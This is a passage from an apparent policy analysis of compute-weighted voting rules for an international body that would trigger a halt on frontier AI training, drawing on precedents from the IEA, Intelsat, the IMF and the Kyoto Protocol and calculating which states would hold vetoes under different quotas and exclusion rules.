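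The IEA used the same approach in March 2026, after war in the Middle East had nearly stopped oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. IEA's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) calls the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. On 11 March, the IEA (2026) announced that all 32 members had agreed to release 400 million barrels from their reserves. IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* describes the usual sequence as an assessment by the Secretariat, a possible recommendation and then agreement among the members. The founders had tried to make this kind of political decision unnecessary. The decision in March worked quickly because the members wanted the same thing. A vote on an AI halt would be much more likely to divide them.

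The agency's voting rules affect its decisions even though its members usually decide by consensus and almost never hold a formal vote. The chairman judges whether the required majority exists, and a minority too small to block usually gives way because it would lose a vote. According to the history, the rules have a "discreet but powerful influence". In a trigger body with the reference weights and a two-thirds quota, a chairman would need to consult only the United States.

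IEA's *Structure* conflicts with the treaty on which emergency measures require unanimity. It gives activating the emergency measures specified in the treaty as an example of a decision that requires unanimity, but the treaty requires unanimity only for emergency measures that it does not already provide for.

### Adapting the procedure to compute

Copying the IEA's reversed vote would not be enough to restrain the United States in a compute-weighted body. If rejecting a halt required only 60% of the weight, the United States could cancel any halt alone with its 72%. In the IEA, its weight is much lower, and it would also need 22 other countries to vote with it.

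Suppose the trigger body kept the 60% requirement and added a similar one for the number of countries, which would mean four of five members. The United States would then need three others to reject a finding, and any two of the others could uphold one. The United States could still uphold a finding alone, because the others have only 28% of the weight.

The bigger difficulty is making the finding, since even an oil shortfall takes judgement to measure. According to the IEA's history, normal supply is fairly mechanical to calculate, but disrupted supply depends on company forecasts and the Secretariat's estimate of the loss. In 1980 the executive director, Ulf Lantzke, told members that the system was meant for events such as embargoes, wars and major natural disasters, not for strikes or ordinary market swings. A 7% loss would therefore not always lead to a finding.

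The US government's audit office, GAO, also warned that poor data on each country's supply could delay the system in a crisis. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* called the 7% figure arbitrary and too loosely measured. Tests of dangerous AI capabilities are less mature than oil statistics, and much of the evidence would come from the developers whose training might be halted. A secretariat would need far more discretion, so states would care a great deal about who ran it.

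The IEA's Governing Board appoints its executive director. If a trigger body filled the equivalent post by a compute-weighted vote with a two-thirds quota, the United States could choose the person who makes the findings. A high rejection quota would make findings hard to overturn, but it would not help if this person declined to make them. The IEA's remedy for an inactive secretariat would not help either, because it relies on an ordinary vote of the members, in which the United States would have a veto at any quota above 28%. The treaty would need a different rule for appointments, such as one vote per state or a fixed term that no single member could cut short.

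### Judging one's own case

A more direct approach is to deny a vote to the state whose model is under review. The five developers with the most compute are all American, so the model that reaches the trigger will probably be American. Without this exclusion, the government with the most votes would then be judging evidence about its own leading companies. Its officials could still join the discussion, present test results and question other members' experts.

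International law offers some support for requiring interested states to abstain. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. This is an imperfect precedent for a trigger body, because a test result need not involve a dispute between states, and a decision that obliges states to stop training is closer to enforcement than to a recommendation on how to settle a dispute.

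The advisory opinion on Mosul is a closer precedent. In 1925 the Permanent Court of International Justice considered how the Council of the League of Nations should settle the frontier between Turkey and Iraq, which was then under British mandate. The Court advised that the Council's decision would be binding and had to be unanimous, but that the votes of Britain and Turkey, as parties to the dispute, would not count towards unanimity. It relied on the rule that nobody can be judge in their own suit. Both parties had agreed by treaty to refer the matter to the Council, much as states would accept an exclusion rule when they joined a trigger body.

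The IEA instead lets countries with a stake in the outcome vote, but makes it hard for them to win alone. A country that stays out of a decision can often avoid being bound by it. Norway, for example, is bound by decisions on emergency measures only if it chooses to adhere to them, and countries that do not join an optional project abstain from decisions about it and are not bound by them. A rule that excluded the United States from the vote would still bind it to the result, which is a lot to ask of a government.

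The main objection to exclusion is that a halt may not happen if the United States rejects it. The trigger body would probably have no way to stop an American training run. The IEA has no formal system of sanctions either. The agency relies on each country's interest in preserving a scheme it may need later, but the *Oil & Gas Journal* editorial still expected Japan and Germany to balk if called on to share oil.

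Countries would have less interest in complying with an AI halt than with an oil-sharing agreement. A country that withholds oil this year may be short of it next year, but it does not depend on others' compute to keep training, and may gain a lead while they stop.

Exclusion would still take away the United States' ability to prevent a halt without breaking any rule. To avoid halting, it would have to defy a finding that it had promised to respect, in front of the states whose cooperation it wants on other matters. If reputation is the main reason to comply, as Finke assumes, this gives members some protection against a capability they consider dangerous, but the protection is weak. The rule might also keep the United States from joining at all, as might any other attempt to remove its veto.

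### Who gains when a member is excluded

Excluding a member also changes everyone else's position. If a member with share e steps aside and the treaty counts only the remaining votes, a member with share s now has a share of

s / (1 − e)

If the United States is excluded, the other four members' 28% becomes the new total. China's share rises from 10% to 35.7% (10/28), which gives it a veto under a two-thirds rule because the other three members hold only 64.3%. If China is also excluded, perhaps because a Chinese model has reached the same level, Member 3's share rises from 8% to 44.4% (8/18), which gives it a veto.

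| Excluded from the reference distribution | China | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Veto at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35.7 | 28.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | China |
| United States and China | excluded | 44.4 | 33.3 | 22.2 | Member 3 |

A rule meant to stop the largest holder from judging its own case can give the deciding vote to its main rival, or to a state with 8% of the world's compute. China would have its own interests in the vote. A halt would stop its frontier training too, but it might accept that to keep the American lead from growing, or vote against the halt if it expected to catch up soon.

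These positions are sensitive to the estimates. At a two-thirds threshold, China has a veto if it holds more than a third of the remaining 28% of votes, or about 9.3% of the original total. Its 10% share exceeds that by less than a percentage point. Under the low estimate for the United States, China's share rises to 18%, which would be exactly half of the remaining votes and enough to block a halt even under a simple majority. In the high-concentration distribution, China would have 12 of the remaining 15 points, or 80%, so excluding the United States would replace an American dictator with a Chinese one at two thirds.

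In the reference distribution, lowering the quota to a simple majority means that nobody has a veto after the United States leaves the vote, or after both it and China leave. A treaty could therefore require two thirds for ordinary votes and a simple majority whenever a member is excluded.

In the smallest group, which excludes both large members, Members 3 and 5 together have exactly two thirds of the votes. They can start a halt if the treaty requires "at least" two thirds. If it requires "more than" two thirds, Member 4 also gains a veto and Member 5 becomes a dummy.

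Even more importantly, the treaty should recalculate the total after excluding a state. If the quota remained two thirds of all votes, including those of the excluded state, the other four would have 28% and could never reach it, so excluding the United States would block every halt. The Mosul opinion avoided this problem by not counting the parties' votes when deciding whether the Council was unanimous.

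In a vote to reject a finding, with the United States excluded and a quota of two thirds, China could uphold the finding alone, because the other three members could not reach the quota without it. China could then keep in place a halt that began with an American model, but it would need two of the other three members to cancel one.

The treaty must also specify which states are too closely involved in a case to vote on it. If an American company trains a model in Abu Dhabi, a rule based on the developer's home country would exclude the United States, while a rule based on where the model was trained would exclude the United Arab Emirates. Under the second rule, a government that expected a close vote could keep its own votes by encouraging its developers to train abroad. Excluding every state with a substantial link to the model would prevent this, but it would leave fewer members to decide,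 and each exclusion would raise the remaining members' shares.

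## How positions change as shares and membership change

Excluding a member changes the shares for one vote. Shares also change more permanently as countries build data centres at different speeds, join or leave the treaty, or form blocs. A treaty on frontier training could easily last long enough for these changes to matter.

### How fast the rest of the world would have to grow

Suppose the United States has a share s of the compute, and we want to know when that will fall to a target t. For each unit of American compute, the rest of the world has (1 − s)/s units now and would need (1 − t)/t. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives the factor by which the rest of the world's compute must grow relative to the United States':

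growth factor = s/(1 − s) × (1 − t)/t

If the rest of the world gains a fraction g on the United States each year, reaching a given growth factor takes ln(growth factor)/ln(1 + g) years. The table starts from the reference share of 72%. In the first two rows, the share must fall just below the stated figure.

| US share falls to | Result | Growth factor | Years at 3% | Years at 11% | Years at 40% |
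|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | US no longer a dictator at a two-thirds quota | 1.29 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Half | US neither dictator nor veto player under a simple majority | 2.57 | 32 | 9 | 2.8 |
| One third | US no longer a veto player at a two-thirds quota | 5.14 | 55 | 16 | 4.9 |

A relative gain of 40% a year is very fast. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, roughly the recent growth rate of worldwide chip sales, everyone else's would have to grow 3.5-fold. Even at that pace, with a two-thirds quota, the United States would keep its veto for four years after it stopped being a dictator.

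### What the forecasts imply

The 3% and 11% columns roughly match two scenarios in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (June 2026). Its default scenario gives the United States just under 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031, China 15%, Europe about 5% and everyone else 11%. The United States would still be a dictator under a two-thirds rule, but by only 2 or 3 points. In the other scenario, Europe builds much faster and reaches 15%, while the US share falls to about 60%. The United States would then need a partner to reach two thirds but would remain a dictator under a simple majority.

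These forecasts measure compute by the electrical power it uses, which overstates China's share because its chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 11% by power but 5% in H100-equivalents. China's own chip industry is unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 23 million. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

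Planned projects suggest a much bigger shift. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up existing and planned AI clusters outside China through 2030. If companies build them all, the United States will have 54% of that total, down from 83% in July 2025. If China had 15% of the world's compute, the American share of the world total would be about 46%, almost the same as in the diffused distribution.

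That result probably depends on one project. Epoch AI's rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents for the Abu Dhabi campus is about a quarter of the Federal Reserve's total. Without the campus, the American share would be about 73%. The campus would use 5 gigawatts of power, little more than 1% of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 forecasts worldwide for 2031. Its share is likely so much smaller by this measure because companies have not yet announced much of what they will build in the United States by then. The list of planned projects is therefore weak evidence that the American share will fall so far.

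Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, the Emirates are the most attractive of ten countries for a new data centre, but a prolonged war in the region would drop them to sixth. In September 2026, Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* that work on the Abu Dhabi campus was continuing and the Saudi company Humain still planned more than 6 gigawatts.

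American policy could also keep compute in the United States. Rainey (2026), in *Trump Defends Data Centers*, reports that on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres abroad, but gave no details. Such a tax would protect the American share of the votes if the treaty counted compute by location.

According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. The formula gives a growth factor of about 0.70, so all other owners together lost about 30% relative to those five in under two years. The United States would reach a 75% share, and become a dictator at a 75% quota, if the rest of the world lost only 14% relative to it.

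### When a state stays out

If China does not join, the total falls to 90 and the American share rises to 72/90, or 80%. The United States could then meet a 75% quota alone. The halt would also not bind China, which has the second-most compute.

China's absence can cost a state voting power even as its share rises. Member 5 goes from 4% to 4.4%, but at a quota of 85% it becomes a dummy. The United States needs 5 more points, which either Member 3 or Member 4 can supply. Member 5 would bring it only to 84.4%. In the full body, Member 5 could complete a coalition with the United States and China.

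If only the United States and China join, the American share is 72/82, or about 88%, and the United States is a dictator even with a quota of 85%. Each further state that joins with some compute reduces this share, so a quota that suits the full body might be too low in its first years.

These results assume that the quota is a percentage of the members' total. China's absence would have a different effect if the treaty instead fixed the quota at 85 votes, with one vote for each percentage point of world compute. The remaining members would have 90 votes. The United States, Member 3 and Member 4 could reach 85 together, but no group could reach it without all three, so each would have a veto.

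Theorists study such changes as ways to tamper with a vote. *Control by Deleting Players from Weighted Voting Games Is NP^PP-Complete* (Kaczmarek and Rothe, 2025) examines removing members to change someone's power, and *Control by Adding Players* (2024) examines adding them. Both find that it can be extremely hard, in general, to compute whether a change with the desired effect exists. This gives a trigger body little protection, because states can calculate the effects of the few changes that are politically realistic.

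### When smaller members vote as one

If Members 3, 4 and 5 vote as a bloc, they have 18% of the votes. At a quota of 85%, the bloc and the United States can win together with 90%, but neither can win without the other. China becomes a dummy because adding its 10% gives the United States only 82% and the bloc only 28%.

The three members could already have blocked a halt at that quota by all voting "no". Pooling commits them to vote the same way, which means neither the United States nor China can win over one of them separately. But the benefit depends on the quota. The table gives Shapley–Shubik scores in per cent:

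| Quota | Members 3–5, separate | Members 3–5, pooled | China, others separate | China, others pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 17 | 5 | 17 |
| 80% | 18 | 17 | 12 | 17 |
| 85% | 27 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 38 | 50 | 18 | 0 |
| 95% | 50 | 33 | 25 | 33 |

At a 75% threshold, pooling by the three members mainly benefits China, which becomes one of two possible partners for the United States instead of one of four. At 95%, pooling lowers the three members' combined score because it replaces two separate vetoes with one.

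The bloc also needs its own voting rule. If it decides by a compute-weighted simple majority, any two members can decide how it casts all 18 points. Members 4 and 5, with 10 points between them, could then cast Member 3's points for a halt that Member 3 opposed.

Real plans for sharing compute could lead to such blocs. The Middle East Institute's *From Crude to Compute* (2025) advises the Gulf states to build national capacity and then connect it across the region. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies, including the United States, to pool their strengths. If the United States voted as one with Members 3, 4 and 5, that bloc would be a dictator at quotas up to 90%.

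Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the European Union has less than 5% of the world's AI compute. If it voted as a bloc today, it would have a veto only at quotas above about 95%. With slightly more than 15% of compute, it would have a veto at a quota of 85%.

### Fixed or updated weights

With fixed weights, every state knows its position when it signs, and no one can gain votes by building more data centres. But the weights become less accurate over time. If the rest of the world gained 40% a year, the United States would have less than half the compute after three years, but its fixed weight would still make it a dictator under a two-thirds threshold. States with growing industries would have little reason to stay. A compromise is to update the weights but limit how far any member's share can fall, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did.

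How often to recount depends on how quickly shares change, and they change much more slowly than compute grows. Starting from 72%, the American share after one year would be about 71.4% if the rest of the world gained 3%, 69.8% if it gained 11%, and 64.7% if it gained 40%. Only the last falls below two thirds. An annual recount therefore looks adequate for the changes in Europe 2031's scenarios, although a quota close to a member's share might require more frequent recounts.

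Frequent recounts also have drawbacks. Each one requires inspections and gives members another chance to dispute the numbers. A member that expects to gain votes at the next recount has a reason to delay a decision until then.

Averaging each member's share over the last three annual counts would reduce the reward for a sudden increase. A rise of 3 percentage points in a member's share would add only 1 point to its voting weight in the first year. The treaty should average shares rather than amounts of compute, because compute grows so quickly that the latest year would dominate an average of amounts.

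### Weights during a halt

Weights based on current training become undefined once all frontier training stops, and they fail even sooner if members stop at different times. If the United States stops first, its weight falls to zero while the others still have votes. If every state but one obeys the halt, the violator is doing all frontier training and therefore has 100% of the votes, which it could use to end the halt legally.

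Freezing the weights at a date before the halt avoids this. The last count completed before the secretariat received the test results that led to the vote is a safer choice than the day of the vote itself, which should not be used because members would see the vote coming and inflate their figures. New data centres take about two years to build even in the fastest countries, but a government can relabel existing chips in a day.

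Frozen weights become outdated in a long halt. If total compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the compute in the last count would be 40% of the world's total after one year and about 6% after three. A halt on frontier training might slow that growth, but companies would still buy chips to serve existing models. Freezing also preserves any dictatorship. If lifting the halt takes two thirds of the weighted vote, the United States could lift it alone for as long as the freeze lasted, even if its real share had fallen.

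The alternative is to keep updating the weights using all AI compute, which does not fall to zero. This would reward stockpiling, because the state that bought the most chips during the halt would gain the most votes on whether to end it and would also be best placed to resume training. Freezing the weights for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and then moving gradually to new ones seems better. It limits the reward for stockpiling in a short halt without keeping old weights indefinitely.

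### Building, relabelling and hiding compute

Updating the weights as compute shares change gives governments a reason to build compute to gain votes, which is awkward in a treaty meant to restrain AI development. If other countries' compute stayed fixed, the United States would need 17% more compute to raise its share from 72% to 75%. Under the same assumption, China would need 59% more to pass 15% and gain a veto at a quota of 85%.

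A government can raise its share more cheaply by relabelling chips it already has than by buying new ones. Most AI compute is outside the leading labs, so if votes depend on the compute available for frontier training, each government has many other chips that it could declare available. Suppose every member has declared half its chips. If China then declares all of its chips, its declared compute doubles, its share rises from 10% to 18%, and the American share falls to 65%. The United States is then no longer a dictator under a two-thirds threshold.

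The opportunity for relabelling may shrink as the labs grow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. Counting all AI compute would remove that opportunity, but it would also give votes for chips that run advertising systems.

A state may also want to hide compute to keep inspectors away from it, or because it acquired the chips illegally. Hidden chips earn no votes, but this discourages hiding them only if the lost votes would have affected the member's position. At a two-thirds quota in the reference distribution, every member except the United States is a dummy, so the others lose no voting power by hiding compute.

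At a 75% threshold too, a member can sometimes hide compute without weakening its position. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. If China left out a third of its 10 points, the American share would rise to 74.5%, and the United States would still need one partner, which could be any other member. If China left out 4 points, the United States would hold 72 of 96 points, exactly 75%, and would become a dictator.

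### Splitting and merging

Members could also try to gain power by dividing their weight between two identities, a tactic studied in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*. In the game [6: 2, 2, 2], everyone must agree, so each member has a third of the power. If the last member splits, the game becomes [6: 2, 2, 1, 1]. All four members now have a veto, and the two new identities together have half the power. If the quota is 5, the same split reduces the member's combined Shapley–Shubik score from a third to a sixth.

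A member that splits in two can at most double its score on either the Shapley–Shubik or the Banzhaf index. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) finds that when several large members split at once, their joint Shapley–Shubik power cannot exceed twice their share of the votes.

In over 95% of simulated random games with 5 to 24 players, *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* found at least one split that raised a player's Shapley–Shubik score. But most splits were harmful, and the players had fairly similar weights, unlike the members of a trigger body.

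These scores also treat the two halves as independent voters. A government that controls both would always have them vote the same way, so they would have the same effect as one member with their combined weight. A state that can already block a halt gains nothing from a second veto. In a plain weighted vote, splitting therefore helps a state only if the treaty assigns votes or benefits according to a power index.

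Splitting a country's compute between two seats becomes useful when the treaty also counts members or excludes some of them. If a decision needs the support of four members, a government that controls two seats needs only two others. The gain is larger when members can be excluded. Suppose the treaty counts compute by location, and American companies move a third of their country's compute, 24 of its 72 points, to a friendly host state. If the United States then had to sit out a vote, the host would have 24 of the remaining 52 points, or 46%, and could veto a halt that required a two-thirds majority.

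Acquiring another member's compute is often more effective than building new compute. Under an ownership rule, the United States could reach 75% by buying 3 points' worth of existing foreign chips or by building 12 points' worth of new ones. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* proves that taking over another member's weight never lowers the buyer's Shapley–Shubik score. A takeover can lower the buyer's Banzhaf score, although a larger weight never makes it harder to win or block a vote.

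### Quotas that reward a small misreport

A false declaration changes a result only if it moves some coalition across the quota. The table shows the smallest overstatement that would create or end a dictatorship or veto in the reference distribution, assuming everyone else reports honestly.

| Quota | Who overstates | By how much | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | the four smaller members together | 71% | US no longer a dictator |
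| Two thirds | the four smaller members together | 29% | US no longer a dictator |
| 75% | US | 17% | US becomes a dictator |
| 80% | US | 56% | US becomes a dictator |
| 85% | China | just over 59% | China gains a veto |
| 90% | China | any amount | China gains a veto |
| 95% | Member 5 | just over 26% | Member 5 gains a veto |

The 90% quota is the most vulnerable, because the members other than China only just meet it. If China declares even 1% more compute than it has, the other members' share falls to 89.9%.

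Small misreports can also change power without creating a veto. At an 80% threshold, the United States and Member 3 have exactly enough votes to win together. If China overstates its compute by 1%, they fall just short. China's Shapley–Shubik score then rises from 12% to 15%, and Member 3's falls from 12% to 7%.

When the quota is above 76%, at least one coalition's total is within 2 percentage points of it, so small errors or lies about compute shares can often affect someone's influence. No coalition's total falls between 28% and 72%. A small misreport therefore gains little when the quota is well inside that range, but only because the United States is a dictator throughout it.

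Overstating compute is easier to prevent than concealing it. Inspectors can refuse to count any chip that its owner cannot show them, but they may never learn about a chip that a government hides.

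## How rules for a dominant member have worked elsewhere

States have designed decision rules for groups with a dominant member before. Intelsat, which ran the first global satellite network, weighted votes by each member's use of the network. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights them mainly by the size of each economy, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change used countries' emissions to determine when it would take effect. A 2026 proposal for an international AI project would weight votes by investment. The table shows whether the United States meets the tests for a dictator or a veto player in each case.

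| Decision | US share | Needed to pass | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, ordinary | 61% | more than half of votes cast | dictator, if enough others attend |
| Intelsat 1964, important | 61% | US share plus 12.5 points | veto player |
| Intelsat 1971, important | 40% at most | two thirds, or all governors but three | neither |
| IMF, changes to its rules | 16.5% | 85% | veto player |
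| Kyoto, entry into force | 36.1% | 55% | neither |
| AI project, ordinary | 52% | more than half | dictator |
| AI project, major | 52% | two thirds, plus two thirds of founding members | veto player |

### Intelsat's interim rules

The United States could have built a satellite network alone. It wanted partners mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and it also needed other countries to accept ground stations. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get.

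Negotiators set each member's votes by its expected use of the network, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because it then included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The choice of what to count favoured some members over others, as it does with compute.

The 1964 treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required the governing committee to seek unanimity and, failing that, to decide by a majority of votes cast. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. For four of these (the type of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches), the margin could fall to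 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

This margin rule differs from a fixed quota because the quota moves with the largest member's share. If that share is s per cent, the quota is s + 12.5, so the largest member can never pass an important decision alone. It still has a veto if the others fall short of the quota:

100 − s < s + 12.5, or s > 43.75

The United States had 61%, well above this limit. It needed 12.5 of the other members' 39 points. Britain (8.4) and France (6.1) together had enough, but France and West Germany (6.1 each) were 0.3 short.

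Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them. European members could therefore block an American proposal together for the first 60 days, but on the four listed matters the United States could then pass it with those three. Forethought explains the lower margin as a way to stop the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently. But each new member reduced everyone else's share in proportion, which would put the three just under 8.5 points, and the United States would then need another partner.

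A meeting also required the attendance of members whose combined votes exceeded the largest member's by at least 8.5 points, for a total of 69.5 at the start. The United States could therefore prevent a meeting by staying away, but it could not hold one alone.

### The American share and its floor

Forethought puts the American share in 1964 at 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%, but the annex in the UK Foreign Office text gives 61.0%. The annex is right, because its 19 shares add up to exactly 100% with 61.0% and only 99.1% with 60.1%. Forethought's figure may have two digits swapped.

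The minimum follows from a limit on newcomers. Their combined original shares could not exceed 17%, and existing members' shares fell in proportion to make room. At the limit, the American share would be

61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6, or 60.1 × 0.83 = 49.9

Only 61.0% is consistent with a floor above half. If newcomers joined one at a time, the floor would be slightly higher, because each would also dilute the earlier newcomers.

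The floor protected the United States' control of ordinary decisions. With 50.6% it could outvote all the other members combined, but with 49.9% it could lose. Forethought describes the floor as a guaranteed veto, but the United States would have kept its veto on important decisions with a share as low as 43.75%, or 45.75% where the margin was 8.5 points.

In practice the committee took most decisions unanimously. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States also got the geostationary satellites it wanted. These stay above one point on the equator, and they suited developing countries because they worked with cheaper ground stations.

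With the reference compute shares, a 12.5-point margin gives a quota of 84.5%. The winning coalitions are the same as at 85%, so the United States keeps its veto. The margin rule prevents a dictatorship even if the compute estimate is inaccurate, because the United States needs 12.5 points from others whether its share is 64% or 78%. The rule fails only if one member has more than 87.5%, because even a unanimous vote then falls short of the quota.

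### How Intelsat removed the American veto

The other members accepted American control partly because the 1964 rules were temporary. The treaty required negotiations on permanent rules, and everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink by then. The United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, so it was willing to give up influence later.

The United States still had to agree to the treaty that ended its veto. The permanent agreement opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) records that two thirds of the states in the interim agreement had to join first, and that they had to hold at least two thirds of its voting shares. The United States had more than half of those shares,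 so the permanent agreement could not take effect without it.

The new rules based votes on actual use of the network (*Article IX*, in a copy hosted by Japan's space agency, JAXA). Some uses did not count, such as ordinary domestic calls between places a cable could connect. No governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally.

Equal sharing helps the smallest members most, proportionally. Suppose a member's use entitled it to 52% on a board of 20. The other 19 governors would each get about 0.63 of the extra 12 points. This would raise a governor with 1% to 1.63%, and one with 10% to only 10.63%.

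The 40% cap alone would not have removed the American veto. An important decision could pass with the support of at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, but the other governors together held only 60%.

The agreement removed the veto by also letting a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes they held. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule the United States. The United States needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. Seventeen governors also made a quorum, so the United States could no longer prevent a meeting by staying away.

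The second route also restrained small members. Three governors with few votes could not block a decision that everyone else supported, and four could do so only if they had more than a third of the votes between them.

The United States stayed in Intelsat after losing its veto. Governments privatised the organisation in 2001, which Forethought attributes mainly to commercial competition and the end of the Cold War. But a veto over an AI halt is harder to give up, because a state that blocks a halt can keep training, whereas a member that blocked an Intelsat decision delayed a network it wanted to use.

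### The IMF's 85% rule

Changes to the IMF's founding treaty and to members' subscriptions (quotas) require 85% of the votes. The United States has about a sixth of the votes and is the only country that can veto these changes alone, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

An undated copy of the IMF's voting table, *eds voting power*, gives the United States 831,401 votes, or 16.50%. The figure still appears current. The IMF listed the American subscription in 2026 as 82,994.2 million Special Drawing Rights, which yields 829,942 votes at one vote per 100,000, and basic votes account for the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* gives 17.43% of voting power, but this is probably the American share of subscriptions, which is higher because it leaves out basic votes.

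The other members together have 83.5% of the votes, 1.5 points short of 85%. The United States would lose its veto if their votes grew by 12% while its own stayed the same. But votes follow subscriptions, and changing subscriptions takes an 85% majority, so the United States can block any such change that would end its veto.

The rule also makes change difficult for everyone else. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025), a study of the IMF's Board of Governors, cites Leech's finding that the 85% requirement severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions. Leech also found that the American score on a power index falls steeply as the quota rises, although the United States keeps its veto. The same steep fall occurs in the reference distribution.

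The United States' veto at the IMF delayed a 2010 package of reforms until 2016. The package was to move 6% of subscriptions and votes to emerging and developing economies. Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* says that the governance part needed the approval of 113 of the 188 members, together holding 85% of the votes, and that the larger subscriptions could not take effect without it. The United States then had 16.75% of the votes, enough to block the reforms, according to Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms*, and American law required Congress to authorise any change in the country's subscription. Congress did so in December 2015, and the governance amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, according to the IMF.

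Another increase has been pending since 15 December 2023, when the Board of Governors approved a 50% rise in every member's subscription and gave members until 15 November 2024 to consent, according to the IMF. Staff proposed a six-month extension, and they were still addressing the deadline in October 2025 in the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). In April 2026, Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters that the Fund's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic that Congress would approve the increase that year. In October, the US Treasury was still trying to secure that approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

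The delay is striking because the increase would barely affect the American share of the votes and the Treasury supports it. A veto can therefore block a decision that no one in the government opposes, simply because a legislature has not acted. If the United States needed a vote in Congress before it could support an AI halt, training could continue for months or years until that vote. When Congress approves the treaty, it could avoid this delay by also authorising the government to vote for a halt.

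### Kyoto and the Russian veto

A dominant member can also affect a treaty by staying out. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Under Article 25, it could take effect only after at least 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

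In the official emissions table, the United States had 36.1%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5%, Germany 7.4% and Australia 2.1%. The 15 countries then in the European Union together had 24.2%. A country needed more than 45% to have a veto on its own, so at first no country had one. The other industrialised countries could reach 63.9% without the United States.

President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. The 55% requirement was still measured against the whole group's emissions, including those of the United States, so the remaining countries could lose only 8.9 points before they fell short. Russia's share was almost twice that. Without Russia, the others had 46.5%, and the Protocol could not take effect.

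In general, if countries with a combined share e refuse to join, and the quota q remains a share of the original total, a country with share s has a veto when

s > 1 − e − q

| Countries refusing | Share remaining | Share needed for a veto | Countries with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | more than 45% | none |
| United States | 63.9% | more than 8.9% | Russia |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | more than 6.8% | Russia, Japan, Germany |

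Japan was only 0.4 points short of a veto after the American refusal, so Australia's refusal would have given it one. But Japan and the European Union had just ratified when Australia announced its decision in June 2002, and only Russia could still hold up the treaty.

Russia's position was valuable. In 2001, negotiators nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its managed forests. In May 2004, the European Union agreed terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised to speed up ratification of the Protocol. Russia ratified it that November, and it took effect on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. The Protocol had met its 55-state requirement in 2002, so the emissions requirement caused the last two and a half years of delay.

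Recalculating the total after the American refusal would have removed Russia's veto. Russia's share of the remaining emissions was 17.4/63.9, or about 27%, well below the 45% needed for a veto. But the treaty could then have started with countries responsible for only 35% of the original emissions. The drafters' fixed total ensured broader coverage but gave Russia more bargaining power.

A treaty on an AI halt would face the same choice if it used compute to decide when it took effect. With the reference shares and a 55% requirement, the United States could keep the treaty from taking effect, because the other members together have only 28%. With the diffused shares, the other four have exactly 55%. They could bring the treaty into effect without the United States, but only if all of them ratified it, so an American refusal would give even Member 5, with 8%, a veto.

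### An AGI project with votes weighted by equity

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) outlines a joint project, modelled on Intelsat, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. Its members would stop frontier training outside the project. The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

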